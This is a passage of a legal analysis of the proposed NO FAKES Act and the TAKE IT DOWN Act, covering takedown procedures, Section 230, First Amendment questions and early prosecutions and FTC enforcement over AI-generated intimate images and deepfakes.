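The bill classifies the new right as intellectual property law for purposes of Section 230, so a social network in California couldn't use that section to defeat Hanks's federal claim. Courts would still disagree about whether the section bars his state claim.

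The easiest question CRS raised is whether Congress has the power to pass such a law. The Constitution expressly lets Congress protect patents and copyrights, but federal trademark law rests on the Commerce Clause, which covers interstate commerce. CRS thought a right of publicity law would likely be valid on the same basis if it regulated uses in, or substantially affecting, interstate commerce. The NO FAKES Act applies only to conduct that affects interstate or foreign commerce or uses its facilities. Anything on the internet should qualify. A flyer printed and handed out in one town might not, but lawsuits over such flyers would probably be rare.

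### A fake video of a mayor

Suppose a resident makes a realistic AI video in which her mayor offers potholes for adoption at $50 a year. She posts it on a video platform under a made-up name and labels it "AI satire." The mayor never said any of this, so the video is a digital replica, and the label alone isn't a defense. But she would probably win in court under the satire exclusion.

The mayor's quicker option is to send the platform a notice. The notice must identify the video and include a signature, contact details and a statement that he believes in good faith that the replica is unauthorized and no exclusion applies. No judge reviews it. To keep its safe harbor, the platform must remove the video "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible." The bill sets no fixed deadline like the 48 hours in the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

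The platform must also remove matching copies that people upload later. It finds them with a digital fingerprint, a code practically unique to one piece of material. The fingerprint doesn't show why someone uploaded a file, so if a local reporter posts the same file to show what the mayor is complaining about, the platform would have to remove that too, although the bill excludes news. The fingerprint might not match an edited copy.

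The platform could refuse to remove the video and would owe nothing if a court agreed that it was satire. If the court disagreed, the platform would owe at least $25,000. It could owe up to $750,000 if the court also found that it hadn't tried in good faith to follow the takedown rules, and 150 displays would be enough to reach that cap. The bill limits a platform's liability to actual damages if the platform had registered an agent to receive notices and reasonably believed that a video wasn't a replica, but not if it reasonably believed that a replica was satire. Since a platform earns almost nothing from one pothole video, it will usually take the video down.

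The resident can respond with a counter-notice. She must sign it by hand in front of a notary, give her address, telephone number and email, explain under penalty of perjury why the video is lawful, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The platform may restore the video after waiting at least 14 days, but the bill doesn't require it to. If an election is ten days away, that wait keeps the video down until after the vote, even if the mayor doesn't sue. If he does sue, the platform must keep the video down or remove it again.

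The mayor may also be able to find out who she is. A court clerk must issue a subpoena for her identity if he files a valid notice, a proposed subpoena and a sworn declaration about its purpose. She would owe at least $5,000 plus his reasonable attorney's fees if he sued and won. He would have to pay hers only if he lost and the court found that he hadn't sued in good faith.

The bill does penalize abuse. Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice owes at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exclusions in good faith counts as such a misrepresentation. A mayor who sends notices against every video that mocks him, without watching them, would be taking a real risk, but one who watches the pothole video and sincerely decides that it isn't satire would not. The same penalty applies to counter-notices, and it would probably frighten the resident more than the mayor.

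EFF's objections fit this example well. Mullin (2026), in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*, argues that the bill would make lawful speech easier to suppress. Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, calls it another layer of internet censorship. Three Republican senators who voted for the bill in committee, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, also raised First Amendment concerns, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. Cruz later asked on the Senate floor whether the law might apply to satire from The Onion or the AI images that President Trump shares. Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the two lead sponsors, replied that the bill wouldn't threaten free speech and was a tool against online scams, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

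Blackburn has the better argument about who would win in court, since The Onion could rely on the satire exclusion. But her reply doesn't address the pothole video, which would probably never reach a court. Two fairly small amendments would help. Congress could limit damages for platforms that reasonably believe a replica is satire, and it could require them to restore a video after a valid counter-notice unless the person depicted sues. Neither would hurt Hanks much, because nobody could reasonably mistake the dental advertisement for satire.

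### The bill in the Senate

The Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill on June 18, 2026, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. Its supporters include Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms, according to S&P Global (2026). María Elvira Salazar and Madeleine Dean have introduced a companion bill in the House.

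On September 30, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected "at least as of now" but said he was happy to work with her. Senator Chris Coons, the other lead sponsor, called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is."

Free speech may not be the only reason for the objection. Raw Story, relying on Politico, described a long feud between Cruz and Blackburn over AI regulation. Blackburn wanted to include NO FAKES in a larger package on children's online safety and preemption of state AI laws. Cruz told the President over the summer that the package had no realistic path through the Senate.

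The majority leader could still schedule debate and a vote despite one senator's objection, but that takes floor time, and overcoming a determined opponent generally takes 60 votes. The House would also have to pass the same text. If the bill hasn't become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, both it and the House version expire. The sponsors could reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but it would need a new bill number and normally go back to committee.

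## The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the legal questions CRS found in it

Congress has already passed a law on one kind of digital replica, the fake intimate image. Before that, over about 12 years, the states had adopted laws against publishing intimate images without consent, often called revenge porn. Some of these laws, such as New York's, expressly cover digitally created or altered images.

When Congress renewed the Violence Against Women Act in 2022, it added a federal right to sue over intimate images disclosed without consent. A victim can ask a federal court for money or for an order against the person who disclosed the image. But the law doesn't mention altered or AI-generated images, and the Congressional Research Service considers it unsettled whether the law covers them. A woman whose former boyfriend posted a real intimate photograph of her could have a federal claim, but she might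 not have one if he had generated the picture with an app.

In October 2023, classmates of two high school students took photos from the students' social media profiles and ran them through "nudify" tools, which make a clothed person appear naked. Miers (2025) recounts in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* that the students' families asked Congress for a federal law. Congress responded by passing the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), sponsored by Ted Cruz, who later blocked the quick passage of NO FAKES.

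### Seven crimes

The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images online, or to threaten to. CRS counts seven offenses:

| Offense | What else prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real image of an adult | The publisher knew or should have known that the person reasonably expected privacy; the person hadn't voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting; it isn't a matter of public concern; the publication was meant to cause harm or did | 2 years |
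| Publishing a real image of a minor | Intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire | 3 years |
| Publishing a digital forgery of an adult | The person didn't consent to publication; the rest as for a real image of an adult, except the expectation of privacy | 2 years |
| Publishing a digital forgery of a minor | The same intent as for a real image of a minor | 3 years |
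| Threatening to publish a real image | A purpose of intimidation, coercion, extortion or causing mental distress | 2 years (adult), 3 years (minor) |
| Threatening to publish a digital forgery of an adult | The same purpose | 18 months |
| Threatening to publish a digital forgery of a minor | The same purpose | 30 months |

A digital forgery is an intimate image of an identifiable person that someone made or altered with AI or other technology. CRS's summary leaves out the end of the definition, which requires the image to be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" to a reasonable person viewing it as a whole, so a cartoon doesn't count. Someone who printed "AI-generated" across a realistic fake could at least argue that it doesn't meet this requirement, although the picture might hurt the person in it just as much as an unlabeled one.

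Under the Act, agreeing to pose for a picture or sending it to someone doesn't establish consent to its publication. The Act makes exceptions for some disclosures, such as those made in good faith to the police or for medical treatment. It excludes child pornography, which other federal laws punish more severely, so its offenses involving minors mainly cover nude images that those laws don't reach.

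The "public concern" element comes from First Amendment law. The Supreme Court has said that speech is of public concern if it relates to "any matter of political, social, or other concern to the community," or is a subject of legitimate news interest. If a newspaper published a real photograph of a senator in bed with a lobbyist whose bill he is sponsoring, prosecutors would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that what the photograph shows is not a matter of public concern, and they would probably fail.

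It's less clear how the element applies to a forgery, because the event shown never happened. A prosecutor could argue that an invented sex act can't be news. Someone who published a fake of two presidents in bed could reply that it was a comment on their alliance. The element doesn't apply to images of minors.

### From a removal request to a fine

The rest of the Act applies to covered platforms, meaning websites and apps that serve the public and either mainly host material from users or regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. Covered platforms don't include email providers, broadband providers, or sites that mostly offer content they have selected themselves, such as a news site with a comment section.

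Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a person who finds an AI-generated nude of herself on a photo-sharing app can ask the platform to remove it. She must sign the request, give her contact details and identify the picture well enough for the platform to find it. She must also state briefly that she believes in good faith that the picture is not consensual, and include any information that would help the platform verify this. She doesn't have to swear to any of it, and the Act sets no penalty for a false request.

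The platform must remove the picture as soon as possible, and by noon on Sunday at the latest. By then it must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies." A cropped copy may not count as identical, so she might have to report it separately. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, suggests that businesses use hashing, a form of digital fingerprinting, to stop removed images from reappearing, but the Act doesn't require it.

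If a platform misses the deadline to remove a reported intimate image, the person depicted can report the platform to the FTC, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't let them sue it. The FTC can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, even from a nonprofit. The person who posted the image has no right to a counter-notice like the one in the NO FAKES Act. A platform isn't liable for removing lawful material if it acted in good faith because the material appeared unlawful.

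### Whether a private message "publishes" an image

The Act doesn't define "publish," which ordinarily means to make something generally known. If the former boyfriend sends the picture only to the nurse's sister, he may not have committed the crime. CRS adds that if a court found the word ambiguous, it might apply the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. But CRS also cites a federal court that treated Twitter's direct messages as publishing. That case concerned a different part of the Communications Act, and the appeals court affirmed on other grounds.

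The Act's exceptions offer another argument for the broad reading, under which sending an image to one person can count as publishing it. CRS doesn't discuss this argument. The exceptions protect people who show an image to a police officer or seek help after receiving one they didn't want. Those disclosures usually go to one or two people, and Congress would hardly have needed to exempt them if sending an image to one person were never publishing. The rule of lenity still supports the narrow reading, and Congress could have written "disclose" or "send" instead of "publish." Prosecutors would have an easier case if the image went to a group chat with 200 classmates than if it went to only one person.

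The FTC's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter*, which its chairman sent to major platforms in May 2026, takes a broad view of the removal duty. It lists messaging services among the covered platforms and messages among the places where intimate content might appear. But the duty applies only to an image "published on the covered platform," so the same dispute could arise over that duty.

### Whether the removal duty covers AI images

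The Act's criminal provisions treat "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries" separately, but its removal provisions mention only the first. Courts generally assume that Congress means different things by different terms, so a platform could argue that it has to remove real images but not fakes, even though the Act's full name includes "Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes on Websites."

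The definitions support the broader reading. The Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, and the headings of the offenses involving real images add the word "authentic". CRS sets out both readings without choosing. The broader one seems clearly better. Oddly, though, it might require platforms to remove cruder fakes that are not a crime to publish under the Act, because the requirement that a fake be indistinguishable from a real image is part of the definition of a digital forgery.

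The FTC tells consumers that the TAKE IT DOWN Act applies to "deepfakes created with artificial intelligence." Platforms can expect the agency to enforce the law on that reading, but courts don't have to accept it.

The same wording affects the 2022 right to sue, because the Act borrows its definition of "intimate visual depiction" from that law. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, published by the state attorneys general's association (NAAG), points out that both sides could use the new Act in court. A defendant would argue that Congress had AI images in mind in 2025 and still didn't add them to the 2022 law. The nurse would argue that Congress didn't need to, because the new Act describes a forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction, which the older law already covers.

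### Section 230 and the defense for access providers

The TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't specify how it interacts with Section 230, which generally shields platforms from liability for users' posts. If the FTC sued a photo-sharing app for failing to remove a picture, the app could argue that Congress left its immunity in place. Courts are reluctant to find that a new law has implicitly repealed part of an old one, and Congress has written explicit exceptions to Section 230 before.

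The FTC could answer that the removal duty mainly covers images posted by users. If Section 230 blocked enforcement, little of the duty would remain. Courts try to give effect to both laws, so the FTC probably has the better argument. A court might compromise by letting the FTC punish a platform for having no request process but not for leaving up a particular image. But platforms could then accept requests and ignore them, which can't be what Congress wanted.

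Because Section 230 has an exception for federal criminal law, prosecutors could in principle charge a platform with the publishing crimes. The Act has a separate defense, borrowed from a 1996 law, for anyone who "solely" provides access to a system or network they don't control. An internet access provider fits that description well, but a social network probably doesn't, because it controls the site where the image appears.

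It is less clear whether the defense covers search engines and app stores. A search engine that only links to an image could plausibly use it, but if the search engine shows a copy from its own servers, prosecutors could argue that it controls the system. An app store doesn't control what people do with a nudify app after downloading it, but it does control the store. CRS notes that few courts have interpreted the defense, particularly for today's internet.

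Prosecutors would also have to prove that the company published the image knowingly. They would usually need to show that it knew what the material was, although courts have sometimes accepted evidence that a defendant deliberately avoided finding out. Hosting millions of pictures wouldn't be enough to prove knowledge. A platform that received the nurse's request, looked at the picture and kept it up would find it much harder to deny that it knew.

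### The First Amendment

The Act restricts images because they are sexually explicit, so a court could apply strict scrutiny. The criminal provisions would have a fair chance of surviving it. The highest courts of Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota, Nebraska, Texas and Vermont have upheld state laws against nonconsensual pornography, most of them under strict scrutiny, though one of the opinions doesn't bind later courts. CRS points out that, like those laws, the federal crimes require a guilty state of mind, cover only identifiable people, and make exceptions for matters of public concern.

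These six rulings are less help with forgeries than with real images, because a forgery doesn't expose private facts about the person's body as a real photograph does. A prosecutor therefore couldn't rely on the rulings alone, and would have to argue more from the harm of a convincing lie and the humiliation it causes. Those are serious interests, and the requirement that a forgery look authentic makes the law narrower.

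The removal duty has no comparable record in the courts. Miers accepts that these images do serious harm, but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship." CRS reports more specific objections from critics, who say that platforms may have to handle removal requests for lawful material and that the user who posted it has no way to challenge a good-faith removal. ZwillGen, a law firm, adds that consent can be hard to establish. A person may say they never agreed, they changed their mind, or the publisher went beyond what they had agreed to. The Act gives platforms little guidance on what evidence to consider or how much to investigate.

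Supporters of the Act, who included some of the companies it regulates, care most about speed. A nurse whose patients can find a fake nude of her needs it removed before a court could hold a hearing. In the FTC's (2026) announcement that enforcement had begun, chairman Andrew Ferguson said the Act gives the public, and especially children, "recourse against digital exploitation and extortion." The removal duty also covers much less speech than NO FAKES would; a mayor, for example, couldn't use it against a video about potholes.

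Most requests will probably concern images that nobody has a good reason to publish. But the removal provisions don't repeat the "public concern" element, so the senator could ask a social network to remove the photograph with the lobbyist. The network would risk a $53,088 penalty by refusing and almost nothing by agreeing. It could argue that publishing the photograph was lawful and that the Act requires only reasonable compliance, but few companies would want to test those arguments over one picture. Congress could fix much of the problem by adding an exception for matters of public concern and a way for users to object.

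No court appears to have ruled on a constitutional challenge to the Act by early December 2026. CRS expected that rulings on state social media laws might guide a court reviewing the Act's removal duty, but those rulings have been mixed so far. In Florida, a judge again said that the First Amendment protects platforms' decisions about content, but in June 2026 he left the state's law to be decided at trial, as Masnick reported on the blog Techdirt. The same month, a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over a law restricting minors' use of social media, according to Masnick and Gellis.

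Minnesota has gone further than Congress by banning nudify technology itself, and Masnick thinks the law is far too broad. Elon Musk's xAI sued over it in July 2026. In September a judge apparently ruled against the company because it had waited almost three months to sue, according to Techdirt's *Judge* (2026). A ruling on delay would leave largely open whether such a ban is constitutional.

### Prosecutions and FTC letters

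James Strahler, an Ohio man, was the first person convicted under the Act. He harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nude images, and sent one woman's co-workers AI-generated videos that showed her having sex with her father. In April 2026 he pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*.

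A judge sentenced him to 15 years in September (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The forgery count carries at most two years, so most of that sentence must be for the other crimes. Much of the harassment also took place before the Act became law on May 19, 2025. But the federal charge did add something, because Ohio has no law specifically on deepfakes.

Strahler's guilty plea left CRS's questions open. He had sent images privately, but he had also posted some to a website, so the court didn't need to decide whether sending a private message counts as publication. A jury also didn't have to decide whether the fakes were indistinguishable from real images. The fakes looked "glossy and mismatched" to one victim, according to Beck in *The Rabbit Hole*.

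Federal prosecutors in New York have charged two other men. A 51-year-old allegedly posted AI-generated sexual images of famous women, including politicians, on a page with at least 2.1 million visits. A 20-year-old allegedly published about 113 albums showing at least 50 women and girls, including images made from yearbook graduation photos. The first case could test the "public concern" element, although a woman's political career doesn't obviously make a fake sexual image of her a matter of public concern.

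In June 2026 the government used the Act to seize two domains, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of fake images and videos of well-known women. The Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* notes that a federal judge found probable cause to believe the sites were violating the Act. Probable cause is a much lower standard than proof at trial, and the judge heard only the government's side. State and local authorities are also acting against deepfake sites. In September, Manhattan's district attorney announced the seizure of 12, with images of 1,200 people (Cole, 2026, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*).

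Beck thinks the Act has been useful against the most prolific offenders but questions how well it will work in smaller, isolated cases. That seems right, because federal prosecutors can't take every case in which a teenager makes one fake of a classmate. For most victims, the removal duty will probably matter more than prosecution.

The FTC began enforcing that duty on May 19, 2026, and opened a complaint website. It had already written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. On May 20 it warned 12 nudify sites that they appeared to have no process for removal requests. The letter (FTC, 2026) says that it "does not reflect a formal determination" of a violation. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still asked victims to report platforms that missed the deadline. As of early December, the agency doesn't appear to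 have sued anyone under the Act.

Nudify sites are a sensible place to start, because a site that makes the images itself has a weak claim to Section 230 protection. But CRS's other questions apply to them too. If the removal duty doesn't cover AI images, the letters have little basis, and a site that returns each picture only to the customer who ordered it could argue that it hasn't published anything. The FTC could also use the general federal law against unfair and deceptive practices. In 2018, before the Act existed, it alleged that disclosing people's intimate images without consent violated that law.

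No court has yet answered any of the questions CRS raised about the Act's wording. Congress could settle one of them, whether the 2022 right to sue covers AI-generated pictures, by amending the 2022 law. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act to do that in July 2024, but the bill expired without a House vote. The Senate passed a new version in January 2026, which also needed House approval. Unless a similar bill becomes law, anyone who wants to sue over an AI-generated picture under the 2022 law will first have to persuade a judge that it applies.
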